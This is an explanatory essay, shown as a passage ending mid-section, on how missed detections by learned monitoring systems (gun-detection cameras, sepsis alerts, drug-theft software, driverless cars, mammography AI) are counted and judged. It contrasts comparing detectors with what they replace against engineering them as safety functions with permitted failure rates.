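# When automated monitoring misses the signal: the reliability of learned detectors in safety work

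## What a missed detection is and how it is counted

An automated monitoring system raises an alarm when it detects a particular kind of event. Hospitals use such systems to look for drug theft and for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Schools use them to look for guns in security camera footage, and cars use them to look for obstacles. Many of these systems identify the event with a learned detector, which engineers train on examples instead of programming with rules.

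A monitoring system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm with no event behind it. A missed detection, or miss, is an event that the system should have reported in time but did not. People discover a false alarm when they investigate it and find nothing. A miss produces no alarm, so people usually learn of it from the harm that follows, and sometimes they never do.

Omnilert's software, which searches security video for guns, has been involved in both a false alarm and a missed detection. In October 2025 it flagged a teenager's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm at a high school in Baltimore County, and armed police handcuffed and searched him. CNN's Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, reported that county officials called for a review that same week. Nine months earlier, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville had shot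 a classmate dead in the cafeteria. According to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025), a school district spokesman confirmed the next day that the same software had failed to detect the pistol.

A miss can also go on for months. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a nurse anaesthetist who admitted to taking leftover fentanyl from March 2025, and daily by June, while the hospital's drug-monitoring software, Sentri7, failed to flag the missing doses. The hospital audited his records only after colleagues noticed him at the end of June, swaying on his feet with his eyes closed. The audit found about five instances of missing drugs that the software should have flagged, along with other discrepancies. It is unclear why the software didn't flag them. The state nursing board mentioned an "initial learning phase",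 an executive of the vendor said in general terms that the product has none, and one outside specialist suspected user error. Hospitals don't have to report such malfunctions to anyone, so nobody knows how common they are.

Reliability engineers call this a hidden failure; it is also called a silent failure. The ISO definition in IADC Lexicon's *Hidden Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, covers failures that are not apparent when they occur. People discover them through a deliberate test or when the equipment does not work when needed, and cannot begin a repair until then.

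### From sensor to response

The detector is one part of a monitoring system. The system watches certain places, people or records (its coverage), and a sensor supplies data about them to the detector. A rule then turns the detector's output into an alarm, which is delivered to a person or machine that acts on it. Omnilert's chief executive told CNN's Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, that when a gun becomes visible, his company's software sends a picture, a short video and the camera's location to a human, who checks that the threat is real. He said that in most cases an emergency response starts within 20 seconds of detection. Errors can occur after the detector has produced its output. In Baltimore County, the school district's security department had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and passed the matter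 on to an officer, who called the police.

The chain matters because people disagree about what counts as a miss. The Nashville district said that the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert told WPLN News that its system "did not malfunction in any way": the school had put the software on about a quarter of its cameras, and the only one of those in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. That camera later alerted on police officers' drawn guns. These statements may all be true. Antioch may have had no miss in the sense of a wrong answer about an image with a gun in it, but it plainly had one in the sense of an event that the school had bought the system to report and that the system did not report.

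The wider definition is more useful for safety, because a missed event harms the victim just as much when the detector is not at fault. The narrower one helps an engineer decide which part of the system to repair. But the wider definition requires somebody to have decided beforehand what the system should report, and a buyer who has not written down the intended coverage cannot count the misses. If the software runs on only a quarter of a building's cameras, for example, the vendor can say that it was never meant to cover the rest of the building.

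The definition of a missed detection also needs a time limit. *Targeted Event Detection* (Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban, 2010) counts an event as detected only if the alarm sounds at least once within a fixed window after the event begins. It treats a later alarm as useless, the same as no alarm. The right length for the window depends on the response, such as how fast a lifeguard can reach a swimmer or how soon antibiotics must start, rather than on the software.

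Some systems must give warning before the event begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a widely used hospital model, examined 1,049 hospital stays in which sepsis developed. In 650 of them, an alert would have fired before onset, by a median of two hours. For the other 399, the paper reports a score above the alarm level at the time of the event, which is no advance warning, and its detection rate of 62% does not count those stays as detected.

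### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most event detectors attach either a score or a label to each piece of data, as *SoftED* (2023) notes in its survey of the field. A score expresses how strongly the data resemble the event. Somebody then picks a threshold, and the system raises an alarm whenever the score goes above it. (A detector that gives only labels usually has a threshold too, inside, where the user cannot move it.)

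Each case ends in one of four ways: the system detects a real event, misses one, raises a false alarm, or correctly raises no alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects, and specificity is the share of non-events for which it raises no alarm. As a hypothetical example, a system monitors 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real events, and is run at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
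|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% |
| Events detected | 90 | 70 |
| Events missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Correct silences | 94,905 | about 99,400 |
| Alarms with a real event behind them | 1 in 57 | 1 in 8 |

The last row is the positive predictive value, and newcomers often find it hard to believe. A detector that is right about 90% of events and 95% of non-events sounds good, yet at the lower threshold 56 of every 57 alarms are false. The reason is the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs among the cases watched. Here it is one in a thousand, so even a small error rate on the huge number of non-events swamps the few real ones. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $b$,

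$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}.$$

If the event were ten times as common, about 15% of the alarms from the same detector at the same threshold would be correct, instead of under 2%.

Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason. At the lower threshold the system is right in 95% of cases, while a broken system that never raises an alarm is right in 99.9%.

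Raising the threshold prevents about 4,500 false alarms but causes 20 more missed events, or one more miss for roughly every 225 false alarms prevented. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the setting. If a false alarm takes a nurse two minutes, 225 of them take seven and a half hours, which many hospitals would accept to find one more case of sepsis early. If each false alarm sends armed police to a school, 225 may be too many for one more detection. Whoever sets the threshold makes this tradeoff, even if they keep the vendor's default.

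Changing the threshold cannot reduce both missed detections and false alarms at once. Lowering it never reduces the number of detections or false alarms, and raising it never increases either. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Setting the threshold picks a point on that curve, and only a better detector or more informative data can move the curve itself.

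Stuetzle and colleagues simulated a stream of numbers whose average and spread were the same during events as in quiet periods, but whose distribution had two humps during events instead of one. No threshold made a general-purpose test for change work well on this stream. The test did barely better than an alarm that goes off at random, and at moderate false-alarm rates it did worse. A detector that used knowledge of what event data look like did far better.

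### What counts as one case

A 10% miss rate means little unless the reader knows what was counted. Suppose a patient develops sepsis, and only one of the eight hourly scores before onset exceeds the threshold. The system detected the case, so its miss rate is zero if we count patients, but it missed seven times out of eight if we count hourly scores. The same problem arises in video, where misses can be counted by event or by frame.

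Counting by event always makes a detector look somewhat better than it is, because one alarm anywhere in the window counts as a detection. To show how much, Stuetzle and colleagues imagine a monkey that ignores the data and rings the alarm with probability $\alpha$ at each time step. Over a window of $W$ steps, it will "detect" a share $1-(1-\alpha)^W$ of events. If the monkey rings the alarm in 5% of minutes and the window is 20 minutes, it detects 64% of events. It also raises about 72 false alarms on a day with no events, so a detection rate is useless without a false-alarm rate.

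Tuttle and colleagues ran the sepsis model silently across three hospitals near Boston and scored the same stays in two ways. The per-patient count used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. The per-prediction count checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours. The model raised 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by patient and 24 when counted by prediction. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a real case scores higher than a non-case, fell from 0.86 by patient to 0.62 by prediction, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It fell further, to 0.53, when they also silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. They suspect that early false alerts were silencing later true ones. The data come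 from one regional system and a version of the model that nobody had adjusted to local patients, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the gap between the two counts is too large to dismiss easily.

It is sensible to count misses by event, because harm occurs by event, and false alarms by alert or by hour, because that is how staff encounter them. Tuttle and colleagues accept the two figures separately but object to combining them into one summary score, because they cover different stretches of time. Their objection seems correct, and it is a reason to distrust any single number that summarizes a monitoring system's performance.

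Counting misses also takes a list of the real events, and the list has to come from somewhere other than the detector. CBS News describes a 2022 study in which the drug-theft software, under an earlier name, searched two years of records from ten hospitals for 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. It found all 22, and sooner than people had. That is 100% sensitivity over thieves whom somebody had caught. Thieves who escaped everyone are in neither the numerator nor the denominator, and the study could not have counted them. (Its lead author worked for the company that then owned the software.)

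### Demands, and failures that repeat

Safety engineers count misses per demand, where a demand is an occasion when a real event is under way and the system is needed. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the safety function does not work during a demand. If sensitivity is counted by event, over the whole chain, with late alarms as misses, this probability is one minus the sensitivity, or 0.1 at the lower threshold in the example above. A site with two demands a year would then average one miss every five years. Industrial standards use the probability of failure on demand to sort safety functions into integrity levels.

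The figure is easiest to interpret for hardware, such as a relief valve that corrodes until it sticks. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, calls this a random hardware failure, meaning one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation. Nobody can predict which valve will stick or when, but IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* gives the ISO view that the failure rate may still be predictable, which is enough for calculation. Engineers can learn a good deal about the next thousand valves by testing a thousand.

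A systematic failure, unlike a random one, is tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can remove, according to *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the body that issues IEC 61508. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015) adds that the failure recurs under the same conditions. The line between systematic and random failures is not perfectly clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Morgan (2018) pointed out that a stray particle flipping a bit in memory is a random event but hardly degradation.

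A learned detector's failures are systematic, since software does not wear out. If it misses a swimmer under low afternoon glare, it will miss the next swimmer in the same glare, and installing a fresh copy of the software will not fix the problem. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and hides the design faults that cause the failures.

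We can still speak of the probability that a deterministic detector will miss, because nobody knows what conditions the next demand will bring. That probability is the share of demands that will occur in conditions where the detector fails. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies this idea to an emergency braking system with a learned sign detector, treating each missed image as a random failure with a fixed probability. The paper acknowledges that the detector is actually deterministic and that, in the worst case, the detector fails on every image in a sequence.

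The same miss rate per image can lead to very different failure rates per sign. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 10% of images, and the system confirms a sign when the detector finds it in at least three out of five images. If the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm fewer than 1% of signs. If instead one sign in ten is faded, and the detector misses faded signs in every image, the system fails to confirm 10% of signs. This second figure depends on the road as well as the detector, because a district with more faded signs will have more misses.

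A measured miss rate applies to the mix of conditions in which it was measured, and the misses may cluster on the same cases. People who accept all the definitions given here still disagree sharply about how far anyone should rely on a learned detector when a miss can injure or kill.

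## The case for judging a monitor by what it replaces

People who run trials of learned detectors, or who operate them, often approach this disagreement by comparing the detector with whoever or whatever it replaces, which missed events too. Radiologists overlook tumours, nurses recognise sepsis late, and drivers hit people they did not see. On this view, we should switch to the detector if doing so lowers the total harm, even if nobody fully understands why it misses what it does. We already license radiologists and drivers without fully understanding their lapses.

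Delay also causes harm. If the old arrangement misses 30 events a year and the new one would miss 20, each year spent studying those 20 before switching means ten more missed events. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, makes this argument on its safety page, citing a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained in a statement, *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human driving record. Anyone who would keep a more harmful arrangement owes an explanation to the people harmed by the events it will continue to miss.

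### Misses avoided, misses introduced and false alarms

A new detector usually catches some events that the old arrangement missed, and misses some that the old arrangement would have caught. Suppose a hospital runs a detector alongside its nurses' routine checks until 100 real events have occurred.

| | Detector catches | Detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks catch | 52 | 8 |
| Routine checks miss | 28 | 12 |

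The routine checks miss 40 events and the detector misses 20, so replacing the checks with the detector would reduce misses by 20. But 28 patients would gain from the switch and eight would lose. This can't be worked out from the totals, because a detector that rescued 20 patients and failed nobody new would produce the same 40 and 20. To separate the gains from the losses, evaluators have to run both methods on the same cases. A randomised trial in which each patient gets only one of the two methods can estimate the net difference, but not the gains and losses separately.

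False alarms then have to come off the benefit. Let $b$ be the misses avoided, $c$ the misses introduced, $F$ the additional false alarms, and $w$ the cost of one false alarm as a fraction of the cost of one miss. Then, counted in misses,

$$\text{net benefit} = (b - c) - wF.$$

If the routine checks raised 500 false alarms over the same period and the detector raised 2,500, the net benefit of switching is $20 - 2{,}000w$. The switch is worthwhile only if a false alarm is less than a hundredth as bad as a miss. As with the choice of a threshold, the answer depends on the setting. Data can't determine $w$, which is a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

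The formula also gives every miss the same weight. If the eight newly missed patients were the sickest on the ward, and missing each one did four times the usual harm, the switch would do more harm than good even with no false alarms ($28 - 8 \times 4 = -4$).

### Two radiologists, or one and a detector

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of mammography screening, is probably the best test of the comparative view so far. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other, commercial software gave each examination a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

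Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women, whom the researchers assigned at random between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is the nearest available count of misses. (It is not exact, because some of these tumours grew after the screening and nobody could have seen them.)

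The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out its being more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. But the trial did not establish that the software reduces misses, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is accurate as a count (82 against 93), but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

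Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. Working backwards from the percentages gives about 338 cancers found at screening in the software group and 262 in the control group, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. So the software group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have made the two groups alike, so most of the other 65 presumably had counterparts in the control group that were still undiscovered after two years. Some of those will surface later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused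 any harm, in which case finding them makes a healthy woman a patient without benefiting her. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many cancers are of each kind.

Specificity was the same in both arms, so $F$ in the net-benefit sum is close to zero, and the best estimate of the benefit is one interval cancer avoided for about every 4,800 women screened. That benefit is small and uncertain, but the software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A screening service that is short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it for that reason alone, given that misses rose little, if at all. The trial does not support using the software without a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every examination. Each woman's mammogram went through only one of the two procedures, so nobody can say how many of the 82 missed cancers a second radiologist would have caught.

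### Driverless cars and human drivers

Crash rates measure misses less directly than interval cancers do, because a car may fail to detect an obstacle and pass it unharmed, or detect one and hit it anyway. Comparing crash rates tests whether the whole driving system does less harm than the drivers it replaces, which is the relevant question under the comparative view, but it does not measure how often the car's detectors fail.

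The latest peer-reviewed comparison is Waymo's own, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The company's researchers worked out human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data, then compared them with Waymo's for eleven types of crash. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

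*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes of their automated cars to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin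 it was 3% higher, based on just two crashes.

Both analyses find that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, but their human benchmarks are far apart. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the one used by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is about 1.3. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police reports from an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Since Waymo's cars do better on either benchmark, that finding deserves more trust than the exact percentage.

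Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes from all companies and found that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This seems a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain most of the benefit, but the exact size of the injury reduction remains in doubt.

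Neither analysis provides much evidence about deaths. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but we would expect only about one at the human rate in their data. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

### Patients whose sepsis alert got a quick answer

Evidence on hospital warning systems is weaker. One of the largest studies to measure patient outcomes examined TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis that monitored 590,736 patients in five American hospitals. Roy Adams and colleagues focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2022). After adjustment for severity of illness, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. For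 patients whom the system also marked as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points.

If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 such patients, which would be a very large benefit. But nobody assigned patients to prompt or slow confirmation at random. A clinician may answer quickly because the ward is well staffed that night or because the case is obvious, and statistical adjustment can correct only for factors in the records. Several of the researchers also disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells this kind of software.

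A more basic limitation is that the study compared only patients whom TREWS had flagged, so it left out any patient the system missed. The study therefore supports answering alerts quickly, but it does not show whether hospitals with the system miss less sepsis than hospitals without it.

### What can go wrong with the comparison

A low average can hide a cluster of identical misses. Waymo's cars, for instance, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses during a period when their overall crash rate was low. Suppose the cars could not handle a hazard that came up once every 10 million miles, and they injured someone each time. Waymo's injury-crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82% to 80%. But over 271 million miles, the same failure would have caused about 27 injury crashes.

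Defenders can answer that human misses also cluster, around alcohol and fatigue, and that nobody can correct every driver overnight. An engineer who finds a cluster in software can remove it from the whole fleet. This is a real advantage, but somebody has to find the cluster first, and an average won't help them do that. Waymo also pools the crashes from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few to analyse. A fault introduced in a new release might therefore take a long time to affect the published figures.

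The result may also not hold for another product or site. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The Waymo studies therefore don't show that automated cars in general are safer than people. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that these cars are safer "on a limited scale". The evidence also has a selection problem, because a company whose cars did badly would have less reason to publish its mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police among the driverless cars of Cruise, a former competitor, but couldn't calculate a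 rate because they had mileage only from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily.

The MASAI mammography result depends on the Swedish practice of double reading. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for the software to replace. A comparison can also weaken over time, for example if clinicians who rely on the software gradually lose some of their skill.

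One reply is to repeat the comparison in each new place, and sometimes the results hold up. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke Health on 205,005 emergency visits at another health system. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, which is very good. The Epic sepsis model, by contrast, did much worse at outside hospitals than its developer had reported. Valan and colleagues tested accuracy, not whether patients did better, so a hospital that reads their paper as evidence of fewer deaths is assuming that its staff will respond to the alerts in time.

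Another objection is that the service being replaced may be neglected, which would make the benchmark too low. In its coverage of the IIHS study, Streetsblog NYC (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues point out that their benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate than those drivers have does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. It also cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models with better safety equipment. The stricter benchmark made little difference in that comparison, but it still included drunk drivers.

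Waymo's reply is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because the drunk drivers are already on its roads. It works less well for a hospital deciding how to spend its money. Software may easily do better than a ward with too few nurses, but that comparison doesn't show whether hiring more nurses would have done better still. MASAI largely avoids this problem because its benchmark, two radiologists per mammogram, is hard to match.

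Finally, the new misses may harm different people from those the switch spares. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. So even with a 68% reduction overall, cyclists could have been much safer or in considerably more danger. Waymo's later figures, over more than five times the mileage, are reassuring, with nine crashes that injured cyclists against 65 expected at the human rate. Gommers and colleagues likewise found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. Checking each group separately is the right response to this objection, and the detectors mostly did well in these checks. But researchers can only check groups that somebody recorded, and they need a great many cases to draw conclusions about a small group.

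That need for numbers limits the comparative view more than any of the objections. The MASAI trial enrolled over 100,000 women, and the difference between 82 misses and 93 could still have been due to chance. A school district can't run a comparable trial for shootings. A supporter of this view could fairly say that the cafeteria at Antioch High School was no less safe with gun-detection software than with unwatched cameras, which would have missed the pistol too. But the district can't show by counting shootings that the software made its schools safer, and it had to decide whether to rely on the software without that evidence.

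## The case for building a monitor as a safety function

Safety engineers often have to protect against rare events. The emergency shutdown system at a chemical plant may go for years without a real demand, and the owner can't wait for accidents to find out whether it works. Engineers therefore start from the harm and decide how often they can tolerate a miss, then design the whole chain, from sensor to response, to meet that figure. On this view, a learned detector is one more component in the chain. Whoever installs it should know how often it is allowed to fail and have evidence that it fails less often than that.

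This view can reject a detector that is better than what it replaces. A detector that would cut a hospital's misses from 40 to 20, as in the earlier example, is still not good enough if the hospital has decided it can tolerate only five. Rejecting it would leave the hospital with 40 misses, which seems perverse. An engineer would answer that the hospital can add the detector without removing anything, as long as nobody relies on it for more than it has been shown to do.

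### From the harm to a permitted miss rate

The work begins with a hazard analysis, in which a team lists the ways the system could contribute to harm and judges how bad each would be. Take a hypothetical public pool where, about once in ten years, a swimmer sinks to the bottom and the lifeguards don't notice. The operator wants cameras to catch these cases, and decides that it can tolerate an unnoticed drowning no more than once in 1,000 years. Then

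$$\text{permitted probability of failure on demand} = \frac{\text{tolerable rate of harm}}{\text{rate of demands}} = \frac{0.001 \text{ per year}}{0.1 \text{ per year}} = 0.01.$$

The camera system may miss one such swimmer in 100. The numerator of this fraction is a value judgement, like the choice of a threshold, and the denominator is often a guess.

The team then uses a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and the failures that could cause it below, to divide the permitted probability of failure among the parts of the system. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event, their probabilities roughly add up, provided they are small. If several independent failures must occur together, their probabilities multiply. At the pool, the alarm fails if the swimmer is outside the cameras' view, the detector misses the swimmer, the lifeguard's pager has no signal,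 or nobody reacts in time. The team might allot these failures probabilities of 0.002, 0.005, 0.001 and 0.002, which add up to 0.01.

A budget like this shows when one part makes the target impossible to meet. At Antioch High School, the gun-detection software ran on about a quarter of the cameras. If a gun were equally likely to appear in front of any camera, the system would fail in about three demands out of four because of coverage alone, however much the detector improved.

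*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* applies the method to a learned component in an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew when they approach a restricted area. The pilots are still the main protection, since they are supposed to see the signs themselves. The hazard analysis therefore rates a failed alert as minor, and aviation guidance accepts a minor failure up to once in 1,000 flight hours.

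An earlier assessment of the same system listed false alerts as a malfunction but treated a missing alert as the same as a system that had stopped working. That was a mistake, because an alert can fail to come while every part is working. The newer paper gives missing alerts a separate branch of the fault tree. It allots the detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights, then tightens this to 2 in 10,000 to allow for an average of two signs and four hours per flight. The detector is therefore allowed to fail to confirm a sign in at most one taxi operation out of 5,000.

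The next task is to turn that figure into a requirement on the network. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the detector must work from 85 metres away. During the pilot's three-second reaction the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20, so a little over a second remains for detection. The system uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, then

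$$P(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This comes to one in 5,000 when $p$ is about 0.124. The paper sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the result to about one in 20,000. A network that misses the sign in a tenth of images thus appears good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

The calculation assumes that images are independent, and the paper concedes that consecutive images of one sign are not. It defends the assumption as a way of setting requirements, and says that engineers must verify the finished system on real sequences without relying on it. This defence is only partly convincing. If one sign in ten were faded and missed in every image, as in the earlier example, the network would still meet the 0.1 limit, but the system would fail 500 times as often as permitted. The paper says that its requirements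 meet the safety target "by construction", but only the requirement on whole signs guarantees this. In effect, that requirement means that fewer than one sign in 5,000 may appear in conditions that cause the network to miss it throughout the approach.

The paper also estimates that engineers need 26,393 independent test images to be 99.9% sure that the network's measured miss rate per image is within 0.012 of the true rate. Images from the same approach are nearly identical, so engineers could need tens of thousands of separate approaches. The paper doesn't yet account for false detections, and acknowledges that this makes its requirements too optimistic.

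### Integrity levels and proof tests

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, sorts permitted failure rates into four safety integrity levels. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification firm, lists each level's range for functions that are rarely called on.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Misses fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 demand in 10 |
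| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

"Rarely" means no more than about once a year. A school's gun detector meets that definition, but a hospital's sepsis alarm is needed more often, and for such functions the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Level 1, the lowest, permits fewer than one per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. If a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a year and its alarm misses 10% of them, that is 10 failures a year, roughly translated, which is over 100 times the Level 1 limit.

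Many learned detectors would fall short of level 1 even if demands were rare. The sepsis model that Tuttle and colleagues tested near Boston gave no advance warning in 38% of cases, which is nearly four times the limit.

For hardware, engineers calculate the probability of failure on demand from two numbers. One is the rate $\lambda$ of dangerous failures that stay hidden. The other is the time $T$ between proof tests, in which someone deliberately operates the device to see whether it works. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the formula

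$$\text{average probability of failure on demand} = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

The division by two reflects how long a failure stays hidden. A device may break at any point between two tests, so on average it stays broken for half the interval before anyone finds out. If a device fails dangerously once per million hours and someone tests it every year (8,760 hours), the result is $0.000001 \times 8{,}760 / 2 \approx 0.0044$. That is about one miss in 230 demands, within the band for level 2. With monthly tests it would be about 0.0004, within the band for level 3. (A device also has to meet other conditions to earn either level.)

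The formula assumes that the test finds every failure and that repair is quick. It also assumes that demands are much rarer than tests, because otherwise a real emergency will usually reveal a fault before a test does. HSE illustrates the effect of a partial test with a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and that the plant can test fully only during a shutdown every four years. The formula gives 0.032. If staff also move the valve part of the way every three months, they catch the failures that account for 0.009 of the yearly rate, and the result falls to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would leave 0.014, because they can't reveal the remaining failures.

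### Why the formula does not describe a learned detector

A learned detector is like the part of HSE's valve that the quarterly test doesn't check. Its failures are systematic, so its misses depend on the input and don't build up between tests. A proof test restores a valve to working order because someone repairs the faults it finds, but running the detector again on the same images a year later gives the same answers.

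The distinction already exists in ordinary safety engineering. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, set out a method that the Norwegian oil industry uses. They describe "test independent failures", which stay hidden in every test and appear only in a real emergency. A valve may close perfectly in tests, for example, but lack the force to close against the pressure of a real incident. Hauge and colleagues add the probability of such failures to the ordinary formula:

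$$\text{probability of failing in a real emergency} = \frac{\lambda T}{2} + P_{\text{test independent}}.$$

For a camera system, the first term covers worn cables and failed cameras and computers, while the detector's miss rate belongs mostly in the second. Suppose the hardware contributes 0.0044 and the detector misses 10% of events. The total is then about 0.104, and testing twice as often reduces it only to 0.102.

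IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate only the random hardware failures. According to Hauge and colleagues, it leaves systematic failures to qualitative measures such as careful design and review, except for some that disable several components at once. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully quote a failure probability of 0.0044 for a system whose detector misses one event in ten. A buyer who relied on that figure would get about 24 times as many misses as they expected.

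Hauge and colleagues report a similar gap in conventional equipment, where manufacturers often claimed failure rates at least ten times lower than those that plants had experienced. One important reason was that manufacturers left out failures they attributed to operation rather than to the equipment, such as a gas detector that an installer had put in the wrong place. The dispute over the Antioch cameras followed the same pattern. Hauge and colleagues include such failures because the buyer wants to know how much protection the installed system provides. Including them seems right for learned detectors too, although the numbers are harder to get.

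### Feeding known signals into the live system

The closest equivalent to a proof test is to present a known signal to the working system and see whether the alarm arrives. For example, a pool operator can sink a dummy and check whether the lifeguard's pager goes off.

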